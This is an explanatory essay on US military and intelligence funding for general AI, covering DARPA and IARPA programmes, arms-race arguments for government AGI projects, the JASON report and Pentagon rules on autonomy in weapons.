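# Military and Intelligence Funding for General AI: Programmes, Incentives and Whether Governments Will Pursue It

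## General AI, narrow AI and how defence research is funded

General AI refers to machines that could learn and do most of the intellectual work people do. The best-documented case of military and intelligence funding for research towards it is the United States, whose armed forces have paid for artificial intelligence research since the 1950s. Between about 2002 and 2014, US defence and intelligence research agencies backed several projects that aimed well beyond any single task.

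Writers on the future of AI have drawn opposite conclusions from those projects. Some took them as a sign that governments would pursue general AI, because no state could risk letting a rival have it first. Others answered that armed forces want dependable tools for particular jobs, or that governments will let private companies build general AI and then buy or direct the result. The debate combines three questions that may well have different answers: whether governments want general AI, whether they will build it themselves, and whether the early funding was evidence of either. A government could want general AI badly and still not build it, if companies built it first. A research agency can also fund an idea for years without anyone higher up adopting it as policy.

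### Narrow, general and autonomous systems

Narrow AI means a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks people can, including tasks nobody built it for.

An image classifier that marks vehicles in satellite photographs is narrow AI. It may do this faster and better than any person, but it can do nothing with a recorded telephone call. A drone that takes off, avoids obstacles and picks its own route is also narrow. It has autonomy, the capacity to choose actions without a person directing each one, but this is different from generality, which is how many kinds of problem a system can handle. A system that could take over an analyst's whole job would be general AI, or close to it. It would have to read reports in several languages, notice that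 two of them conflict, work out which source to doubt, brief a minister, and learn a new subject from scratch when its office moved from missile sites to grain prices.

Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, make the same distinction, drawing on long experience managing Pentagon research. They point out that a chess program does not know it is playing chess, and that nobody can coach it to do a very different task. Narrow systems also tend to fail suddenly and completely in situations their designers did not foresee.

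Researchers have no agreed test for the "general" in general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, traces the research field of that name to a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling in 2001 and published in 2006. Wang and Goertzel define an AGI as a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience, though it need not solve every problem. Other researchers mean a system that can solve whatever humans can solve, and a few mean a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. Wang therefore treats announcements that AGI has arrived as personal opinions. The term is recent enough that an agency could have funded work on general systems in 2002 without using it, which matters when reading old funding documents.

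Superintelligence, in the older sense, is AI well beyond human ability in nearly all fields. Since September 2026, US agencies have also used "super intelligence" as their official term for any AI, whatever its ability.

The term "cognitive architecture" comes up constantly in the older projects. It means a fixed design for a whole mind (memory, perception, learning and choice of action), intended for many tasks. Brachman and his co-authors describe the sketch of one that they and their colleagues used at the Pentagon's research agency from 2002. Sensors feed a perception layer, which connects to short-term memory and to a long-term store of knowledge. Some processes react automatically, others deliberate and plan, and a further set monitors the system's own reasoning. Learning is not a separate component because it should happen throughout the system. The idea behind such designs is that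 intelligence comes from how the parts interact, so the best available vision program connected to the best available planner would still not be very intelligent. One survey that Brachman and his co-authors cite catalogued 84 architectures from more than 900 projects.

### Who pays

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the most prominent agency in this history. It has been part of the Pentagon since 1958, and its purpose is to develop technologies that keep the American military ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a presidential request to Congress of $5.039 billion for 2027. Only part of that money goes to AI, but *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) reports that DARPA provided most of the country's support for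 AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) follows the DARPA model but serves the intelligence agencies. The US government set it up in 2007 under the Director of National Intelligence, and it has run about 90 research programmes since then, according to IARPA's *History*. It passes results to the agencies that might use them and deploys nothing itself.

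The Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research are less famous than DARPA, but they funded AI research earlier. In the 1950s their parent services paid for most of the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose General Problem Solver of 1957 was an early attempt at a single program for many kinds of puzzle. Both offices fund basic research, the Pentagon's budget category for science with no specific product in view. *Artificial Intelligence Basic Research Directions at the U.S. Air Force* (Revesz, 2014), a survey by a former programme officer at the Air Force office, put the Pentagon's basic research budget at about two billion dollars a year. It ranked the naval office first by budget, the Air Force office second, the Army's equivalent third and DARPA fourth.

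In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. According to the National Research Council's history, DARPA managers had to defend AI from then on by its immediate usefulness. If every proposal for a broadly intelligent machine has to include a military application, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the agency wanted the application or the machine.

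### One programme from start to finish

At DARPA and IARPA, a programme is a funded effort of fixed length with one manager, several competing teams and tests between phases. At IARPA the manager must first answer the "Heilmeier Questions", named after a DARPA director of the 1970s. The agency then publishes a solicitation, often called a broad agency announcement, stating what research it will pay for, and universities and companies reply with proposals. DARPA asked for ideas on parallel computers in February 1988 and had 42 responses by June, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). The paperwork has since changed somewhat. ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* describes a recent solicitation that offers companies agreements to build prototypes.

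DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme, which the National Research Council describes in detail, went through nearly every stage. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, began it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words of English from any speaker. His advisers cut the target to 1,000 words, on a restricted subject, from a limited number of people in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years. The five main groups working on it were Carnegie Mellon University, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the firms SDC and BBN.

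Five years later Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and BBN one. Nobody tested the system that SRI and SDC had built together. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But DARPA had not specified at the start exactly how it would run the tests, and its managers and the researchers argued about whether the programme had succeeded. The agency ended it without funding the five-year follow-up programme that Roberts had intended.

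Work on speech recognition continued after the cancellation. IBM kept working on it, and James and Janet Baker, former students on the Carnegie Mellon project, founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and released a successful dictation program in 1997. When DARPA returned to the subject in 1984, it agreed the tests with the researchers beforehand and then ran them every year. Successful techniques spread quickly among the teams, although the arrangement may also have narrowed the range of ideas they tried. A funder of general intelligence would find such tests harder to set. Speech recognition can be scored by counting misheard words, but researchers still disagree, as Wang notes, about how to measure generality.

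In 2017 IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, said that the agency reviewed its contracts every six months and spent a quarter of its budget on test and evaluation (Government Executive, *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*, 2017). About 70 per cent of its work was transferred to an intelligence agency. Matheny thought 50 per cent would be healthier, because he took a higher rate to mean that the problems were too easy.

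GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, found DARPA's records too inconsistent to give a reliable transfer rate for 150 completed programmes. After looking closely at ten projects, the auditors traced successful transfers to demand from the military or the market, sustained DARPA interest in the field, early work with the eventual user, and clear technical goals, according to Defense One's *GAO* (2015). General AI research fits this list badly because it has no obvious first customer and its goals are hard to define as targets a team can meet by a set date.

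### Why no budget line says "general AI"

The Pentagon's budget sorts research by type of work rather than by subject, so nobody can look up how much it has spent on general AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the budget codes, which run from 6.1 for basic research towards testing and operational systems. The three earliest categories totalled $21.5 billion in fiscal year 2024. They include Defense Research Sciences, DARPA's basic-research line, which covers subjects from mathematics to materials, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*.

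In 2014 there was no clear budget item for AI of any sort. Revesz explains that the Pentagon's research offices are organised around military missions, whereas universities and the National Science Foundation are organised by academic subject. None of the Air Force research office's six directorates had "artificial intelligence" in its name. DARPA's budget in the 1990s had no separate line for AI either. The National Research Council found AI money within three broader budget lines: intelligent systems and software (about $60 million in 1995), the merging of battlefield data, and basic information sciences, which fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996.

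The missing budget line is therefore weak evidence that governments had no interest in general AI. The wording of solicitations is better evidence, though it is easy to read too much into a phrase. Revesz quotes an Air Force announcement on models of human thought that welcomed work linking cognitive modelling with "artificial general intelligence". This shows that the office considered the field worth some funding, but not that there was a national policy of pursuing it.

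### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA had already made one attempt at broad machine intelligence, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. It cost just over $1 billion, according to accounts that Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Robert Kahn, then head of DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid, with tools and chip-making services at the bottom, followed by microelectronics, new computer designs, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. Progress in each layer was meant to support the layer above. Roland and Shiman summarised the goal as machines that would run ten billion instructions a second "to see, hear, speak, and think like a human".

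Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell this to Congress, where Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was causing alarm. Cooper insisted on products that the armed services could recognise: a driverless land vehicle for the Army, a "Pilot's Associate" to advise fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. Federal spending on AI research then rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council.

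Much of the plan rested on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. DARPA hoped for one generic system that would serve any application, but its contractors never managed to combine the necessary abilities in a single program. Separate expert systems were also hard to combine. Brachman and his co-authors recall that when the Pilot's Associate team at Lockheed first joined its five expert systems, each followed its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice. The land vehicle made its first cross-country run on sensor data in August 1987. Over the following year it reached 5 kilometres an hour and completed about three-quarters of its test routes. DARPA cancelled its funding in 1988.

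By then the agency was losing interest in the top of the pyramid. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 had hurt the programme. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, doubted that expert systems would deliver and withdrew support from them. Stephen Squires, who managed the work on new computer designs, turned to building a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. A government-wide plan for high-performance computing adopted much of the hardware work but left out the AI. Strategic Computing formally ended on 30 June 1993, which, according to Roland and Shiman, drew almost no notice.

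To explain the failure, they first compare Strategic Computing with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had most of their components in hand or within reach, so a good plan could bring them together. Strategic Computing's components had not yet been invented, and no plan could connect them in advance, although DARPA's managers tried at least eight. John Alic, in "Computer technology", a 2003 review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, thought it misleading to call the whole programme a failure because its aims were too mixed for a single verdict. DARPA also had to please armed services that had little patience for research that did not lead to a foreseeable weapon.

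Alic has a point, since the programme produced tools that people used. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and a planning program called DART helped the Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. But DARPA had raised a billion dollars on the promise of broad machine intelligence, and the armed forces got several good but narrow systems.

Roland and Shiman suspected that Strategic Computing had always been more packaging than substance, because an agency that wants a billion dollars in new money from Congress has to promise a great deal. That may be unfair to Kahn, who seems to have believed in the pyramid, but the pressure to promise so much is still a reason to discount the grander claims in any DARPA proposal.

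For the rest of the 1990s DARPA avoided grand designs and funded planning aids, vision, speech and machine learning separately. In 2002 Brachman became director of its computing office, and that year the office launched an initiative on cognitive systems whose central aim was once again an integrated mind.

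## The case that governments will pursue general AI

People who took the 2002 initiative as a sign of what governments would do were usually relying on an argument about incentives. The argument starts from what general AI would be worth to a state, so it would hold even if DARPA had never paid for a cognitive architecture. It has four premises:

1. General AI would bring a large military and intelligence advantage.
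2. Governments can see this, or will see it in time.
3. No government can rely on its rivals to abstain.
4. The research costs little beside a defence budget.

The conclusion is that at least one state will pursue general AI. "Pursue" could mean funding a few university groups or running a second Manhattan Project, and predicting the larger effort requires considerably stronger premises.

### The premises at their strongest

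General AI would plausibly bring at least a modest military advantage. If a program could do an analyst's whole job, an agency could run thousands of copies day and night and move them to a new subject whenever a crisis broke out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues for a much larger advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He is writing about superintelligence in the older sense, which he expects soon after general AI. He compares its advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years,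 so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He believes such a lead could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, for instance by making it possible to find submarines that are now too quiet to locate.

The Gulf War figures show what better weapons can do once an army has them, but not how quickly a lead in AI would turn into weapons. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes debate over whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. Still, even if a government's advisers gave Aschenbrenner's version only a one-in-twenty chance of being right, the government would have a reason to spend something.

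There is some evidence that people in the armed forces were thinking early about international competition over general AI. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discussed "motivational defeaters", reasons why people able to build AI beyond the human level might choose not to or might stop others from doing so, with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. In a footnote, he reported their consensus that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. More recently, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, called on the military profession to help the "Free World" win the AGI race. Neither source represents government policy, but both show that the idea was circulating among officers.

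The premise about rivals is a prisoner's dilemma, which researchers have since modelled in detail for AI races. A state that continues takes the lead if its rival stops and avoids falling behind if its rival continues. An agreement helps only if each side can check on the other and cheating brings little reward. Aschenbrenner thinks the reward would be too high. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a world with no nuclear weapons, where the first state to break the rules could overpower all the others.

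In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik quotes the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to develop. Tomasik adds that bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers have worked reasonably well. The premise is therefore safer as a claim that governments will hesitate to trust one another than as a claim that agreement is impossible.

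The Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $100 million a year, a very small part of the Pentagon's spending at the time. When funding research on general AI meant paying universities and a few contractors, any large military could afford it. Training the most capable systems has since become far more expensive, and later versions of the argument differ most from the early ones on cost.

### What armed forces would use it for

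Military planners around 2010 had practical reasons to want machines that could think. Officers had to staff command posts, and this need was more immediate than gaining a decisive lead over China or Russia.

The US military had more data than its people could look at. It had 10 Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007, and each could send back hours of video. In 2010 Lieutenant General David Deptula, the Air Force's head of intelligence and surveillance, warned that the service would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) reported that his warning was coming true. DARPA's *Strategic Plan 2009* raised a similar problem, describing computers as good at processing raw data but poor at turning it into something a commander could act on. The military also had too few linguists to translate what it collected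 or to go out with every patrol.

Staff were expensive too. Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, told his superiors in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010) that manpower cost more than energy or maintenance, yet research on reducing it had received much less attention. In an Air Force news article, *Air Force's 'Technology Horizons' makes science fiction a reality*, he gave the example of the combined air operations centre, where several hundred people helped to assemble the orders assigning each day's flights. Software could take over many of the steps in that work. DARPA listed its work on "cognitive computing" under the heading "Increasing the Tooth to Tail Ratio", which means raising the ratio of fighting forces to support staff.

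Speed was another attraction. Dahm expected autonomous systems to give the Air Force an edge over any enemy still planning and deciding at human speed. But he also saw that an enemy could put highly adaptive systems into service sooner by skipping safety certification. American engineers had no method of certifying that such a system was safe to use, because it could meet far more situations than anyone could test. The risk of falling behind gave generals a reason to fund the research even if they did not trust the machines.

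Narrow AI could do each of these jobs, with one program to sort video, another to schedule flights and a third to translate, but people would still have to connect the programs, notice when a situation is new and decide what to do about it. DARPA wanted computers that could learn from experience and "respond intelligently to new and unforeseen events". An agency that tries to save as many staff and as much time as it can therefore ends up asking for something close to general AI, even if it doesn't use the term.

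DARPA also had an institutional reason to fund research on general intelligence. President Eisenhower created the agency after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to keep foreign technology from surprising the United States, and it later took on the task of surprising America's adversaries. The 2009 plan quotes a military history's claim that none of the most important weapons of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, began with a request from the armed forces. DARPA managers could therefore fund this research without a military request, which makes their funding weaker evidence of what the rest of the government wanted.

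### McGinnis on why states would not give AI up

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that competing states could neither abandon AI nor regulate it effectively. He was answering Bill Joy, formerly chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned in 2000 that people would lose control of intelligent machines. Joy wanted researchers to abandon the technologies that might lead to such machines, a policy he called "relinquishment". McGinnis agreed that the machines were plausible and called them strong AI, by which he meant much the same as general AI.

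McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up AI on its own, rogue states would have a greater incentive to develop it, and the world would lose the protection of the country he considered best able to keep the peace. He saw a global agreement as the only realistic alternative, but thought it would fail for the same reasons nuclear disarmament had failed. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it was to persuade a government to give up weapons that brought it power and prestige, and international institutions could not verify that a country had stopped working on them.

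Verification would be even harder for AI. A nuclear bomb requires heavy infrastructure and relatively few technologies. Researchers might reach strong AI by many routes, some still undiscovered, and they needed so little equipment that they could work in a garage. Institutions no richer than colleges were already doing the research. McGinnis doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the inventions would have so many profitable uses.

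Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath, like the Hippocratic oath, not to work on AI that could displace humanity. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast, that governments needing better computing for defence would stop others from keeping the oath, and that private industry would tempt the rest to break it. Even sincere scientists would struggle to comply, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI.

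McGinnis thought governments could not stop AI but could influence which kind people built. He therefore wanted the United States to support civilian research into "friendly AI", which would not use its autonomy to endanger humanity. He thought this achievable because AI would not inherit the selfish drives that evolution gave to animals. A machine might still be indifferent to human welfare, but he thought programmers could correct this by making it weigh human values. He acknowledged that developers might produce something worse if they made versions of an AI compete with one another. He hoped that if friendly AI kept a head start, it could help find defences against unfriendly kinds. It could also help governments analyse the risks of other new technologies.

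He proposed grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing among proposals. He thought a prize would not work, because officials could not write a specification for friendly AI or say what the finished product would look like. The programme would start "quite modest and inexpensive" and grow if it produced results. He also wanted the armed forces to continue with battlefield robots, which he thought might reduce deaths, and he saw no necessary link between those weapons and strong AI.

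So McGinnis supports only part of the incentive argument. He predicted that states would refuse to stop AI research, but they could refuse and still leave the research to universities and companies. He thought competition might eventually push states towards military uses of strong AI, but he did not forecast a government project to build it. His case against a treaty also rested on research being cheap and easy to hide. A government would have trouble hiding the largest computing centres that AI developers now build or plan, though inspectors might still not be able to tell what the computers were doing.

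### From incentives to a forecast

Other writers soon used these incentives to predict what governments would do. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that an arms race could push states to pursue even very dangerous research, because a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage. If so, knowing the danger would not be enough to stop a government. Tomasik thought there was "a decent chance" that governments would build general AI first. If Google or Facebook got close, he expected the US military to take over the project, unless the military was secretly ahead already. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as proof of what the US government could do when it tried. He also listed ways private developers might avoid a takeover: a sudden, unforeseen leap, successful secrecy, or a move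 to a country that would protect them.

In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and possibly by late 2026. He expected a consensus to form among scientists, executives and officials as AI improved. A frightening demonstration, such as AI helping a novice make a biological weapon, would then alarm Washington. The discovery that Chinese spies had broken into the leading laboratories might do the same. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily.

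He did not think the government would necessarily own the result. It might work with companies as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with AI companies and cloud providers. He thought the state would have to be involved because companies could not protect their work from Chinese intelligence and because no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also doubted that companies racing one another would slow down when safety required it.

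Aschenbrenner used two precedents to explain how a slow government could act suddenly. In early 2020 American officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project took longer to get going. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, officials set up a committee and gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full effort began only in December.

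The government did respond in both precedents, so they show that a late and enormous response is possible, but not how often one occurs. Both also involved an emergency that officials could not ignore, a pandemic in one and a world war in the other. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of general AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A later date would delay the government project without ruling it out. A more basic problem is that Aschenbrenner describes his claim as a prediction, but much of the chapter explains why the country will *need* a government project, and governments often fail to do what they need to do. The idea did reach Washington quickly, however. In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

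In this version, general AI could not be built in McGinnis's garage. Aschenbrenner expected a computing cluster that would cost a trillion dollars, more than the Pentagon's budget for 2024, and use about 100 gigawatts of power. So although research programmes are cheap beside a defence budget, building the most advanced systems is not, at least on his figures. Most states could not afford to compete. The United States and China might still pay if their leaders thought the advantage would be decisive, so the argument now depends almost entirely on the size of the advantage.

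### Denying general AI to others

By 2025 some writers on AI safety were also predicting that governments would try to stop anyone else from having general AI. The motive is the same as for pursuing it. If general AI could upset the balance of power, a government would worry about terrorists, smaller states and even its own companies having it, as well as its main rival. Government control could begin quietly, with officials asking a company to keep them informed and the company understanding that export-control law might come next. Aschenbrenner imagines an arrangement like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that gave up their own projects.

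Governments have had mixed success with this kind of control. They greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, slowed missile technology somewhat, and failed to contain cryptography. Like nuclear weapons, general AI takes resources that governments can watch and restrict, in this case scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. But a finished model, like cryptographic software, is a computer file that a thief can copy in full.

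Denying general AI to rivals also complicates the prediction that governments will pursue it, because a government can restrict a rival's supply of chips and help its own companies guard their secrets without training any AI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons while they were enemies, so two rivals may also agree to keep general AI from third parties.

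### A worked example

In the incentive argument, a government weighs a guaranteed cost against a small chance of a very large loss. This example uses invented figures to show what the result depends on.

Suppose a state fears that a rival will get general AI first and use it to inflict a strategic loss of $5 trillion. The state estimates a 0.2 per cent chance of this each year if it has no programme of its own. The expected loss is then 0.002 × $5 trillion, or $10 billion a year, while a research programme would cost $2 billion a year.

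It is tempting to compare the $2 billion with the $10 billion and conclude that the programme is a bargain. But that comparison is right only if the programme removes the risk completely. What the state actually buys is a change in the probability. Write p₀ for the yearly chance of the loss without the programme, p₁ for the chance with it, L for the size of the loss and C for the yearly cost. The programme is worth its cost when

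(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

With these figures the programme has to lower the yearly chance by at least 0.04 percentage points, which is a fifth of the risk.

| Effect of the programme | Yearly chance of the loss | Change in expected loss per year | Net result per year, after the $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 0.10% | $5 billion lower | gain of $3 billion |
| Cuts the risk by a twentieth | 0.19% | $0.5 billion lower | loss of $1.5 billion |
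| Makes no difference | 0.20% | none | loss of $2 billion |
| Provokes the rival to speed up | 0.25% | $2.5 billion higher | loss of $4.5 billion |

Higher stakes do not always strengthen the case for spending. If the loss were $50 trillion, a programme that cut the risk by a twentieth would be worth $5 billion a year and would now pay for itself. A programme that made no difference would still waste $2 billion, and one that provoked the rival would leave the state $27 billion a year worse off. Someone who thinks the stakes are enormous, as Aschenbrenner does, should therefore care a great deal about whether a programme lowers or raises the risk.

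Small programmes are much easier to justify. With the original loss of $5 trillion, a programme costing $50 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by 0.001 percentage points, a two-hundredth of the risk. Training a few people to recognise a foreign breakthrough might be enough to do that. A state with no intention of building general AI could sensibly pay for this, so a few modest research programmes are poor evidence that a state intends to build it.

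The weakest premise, which the usual list omits, is therefore that a state's own programme would make it safer. If companies in the same country are already building general AI, public research money may change very little. *Against Racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, questions whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers, and predicts that racing would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability. *Keep the Future Human*, an online work opposed to building AGI, argues that the whole race rests on an unstated assumption that the state that develops AGI will be able to control it. If that assumption is wrong, winning the race could be as bad as losing it.

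Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal the key methods from American laboratories, so government security might greatly affect who is ahead. A two-year lead would also leave time to deal with safety problems, which a two-month lead would not. If he is right, the best use of public money may be to protect the companies' work, a much smaller task than running a government AGI project.

The missing premise weakens the argument more as advice than as a forecast. Governments act on what their officials believe, and officials who fear a rival may never work out how much difference their own spending would make. Alarm over Japan had already helped secure funding for Strategic Computing, and similar alarm about general AI could do the same, whether or not the spending made anyone safer.

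## The case that armed forces want dependable narrow systems

The incentive argument assumes that armed forces would want general AI if they could have it. Critics dispute this on grounds of control and value. The control argument is that commanders need machines whose behaviour they can predict, and a machine that can do almost anything is hard to predict. The value argument is that even a perfectly obedient general AI might win few wars, because armies seldom lose for lack of cleverness. A government could accept either argument without accepting the other.

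### Why generality makes testing harder

Engineers test a narrow system by listing the conditions it will meet and trying it in a representative sample of them. Suppose a navy buys software that finds mines in sonar images. With five types of mine, four types of seabed and three depths, there are 60 combinations, and a test team can run hundreds of trials of each. But suppose the navy wants a system to do all the work of the minehunting staff, from reading intelligence reports to choosing search areas and ordering spare parts. Nobody can list the conditions that system will meet, because the navy is buying it to handle situations nobody predicted. Dahm identified the same problem with highly adaptive autonomous systems in 2010.

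The computer scientist David Parnas made a harsher complaint in 1985, after resigning from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) recounts his reasons. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but nobody would know the characteristics of either before the battle or be able to test the software under realistic conditions. Other military software became reliable because people repaired it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

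A missile shield has one job, however, so it is narrow by any ordinary definition. Parnas's case shows that even a narrow system can be untestable if the enemy controls the conditions it operates in. Buying narrow systems therefore does not remove the problem, though generality makes it worse.

### The JASON report

In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* that the Pentagon's spending on AGI "should be modest", because the field was not advancing quickly. The group thought AI that helps people do their jobs better was much more promising and deserved significant support. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the report described AGI as "at most a small part of AI's relevance to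 the DoD mission". JASON still wanted the Pentagon to follow the subject, with knowledgeable staff to track the fastest-moving areas of AI and a basic research budget to invest in them.

JASON also warned against reading military interest in autonomy as interest in general AI. In extracts published by the Federation of American Scientists, the group distinguishes the autonomy of a person or an AGI, which sets its own goals, from that of a weapon, which only follows a possibly complicated set of rules in response to its sensors. JASON considered existing weapons of this kind "not even a small step" towards the autonomy of an AGI.

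JASON's engineering worries were about the neural networks behind most recent progress in AI, including progress on narrow tasks. Researchers had not systematically addressed whether these networks were reliable, easy to maintain and debug, or open to attack. The networks were so intricate that engineers had little sense of how they would fail. JASON doubted that the usual methods of verifying software would work on them at all, and thought this might block their military use, especially in lethal systems.

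JASON's judgement of the pace of progress is badly out of date. The group saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI, as ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* reported, and based its case for a modest budget on that view. By December 2025, a defence bill before Congress would have required a Pentagon steering group to study technologies that could lead to AGI, including the most advanced commercial models (DefenseScoop, 2025). Its engineering worries remain more relevant. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that a small change to a model's training data can alter its behaviour in significant ways that are hard to trace. Armies have good reason to retrain a model on fresh data from the front, but testing each new version can take longer than building the next one.

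### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has since replaced the original. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has chosen, as some homing missiles do.

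Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force, DefenseScoop (2023) reported. The Pentagon must also verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. Senior officials review some weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

The directive's text strongly supports the control argument, but the record of its use is weaker evidence. The directive bans no type of weapon, and as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to Lawfare. Breaking Defense (2023) said this could be because no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or because any that did had received a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the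 directive made clear what an appropriate level of human judgment was or who would decide.

The directive also leaves out most of what a general AI might do for an army, because a system that plans supply convoys or writes software is not a weapon. Even software that chooses targets for a whole force fits poorly under rules that officials usually apply to individual drones and missiles. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon in its own right.

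In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton were still discussing revision as one possible remedy, so the 2023 text was probably still in force then.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that AI used throughout national security is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and controllability means that people can monitor a system and correct it. Narrow systems have an advantage on both. But robustness includes maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was meant for, where narrow systems tend to fail suddenly. A commander worried about surprises might therefore have a reason to prefer a more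 general system. The memorandum also tells agencies to give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay, so the White House evidently does not think that control requires narrow AI.

### Staff work and the pressure of war

The control argument is strongest for weapons and much weaker for office work, where staff can check what a model produces. An officer can compare a summary with the original report, and a programmer can test the code a model has written. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes new procedures that took effect in September 2026. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial, announced a month later, of AI for managing classified information. Classified documents can be about anything from submarine engines to a foreign minister's health,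 so a program that knows only one subject would be of little use for managing them. General-purpose models are not yet general AI in the full sense, but they can do many staff jobs for which no army would have commissioned a separate tool.

Checking every result takes time, and people under pressure may stop doing it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not amount to control, because AI that recommends targets leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

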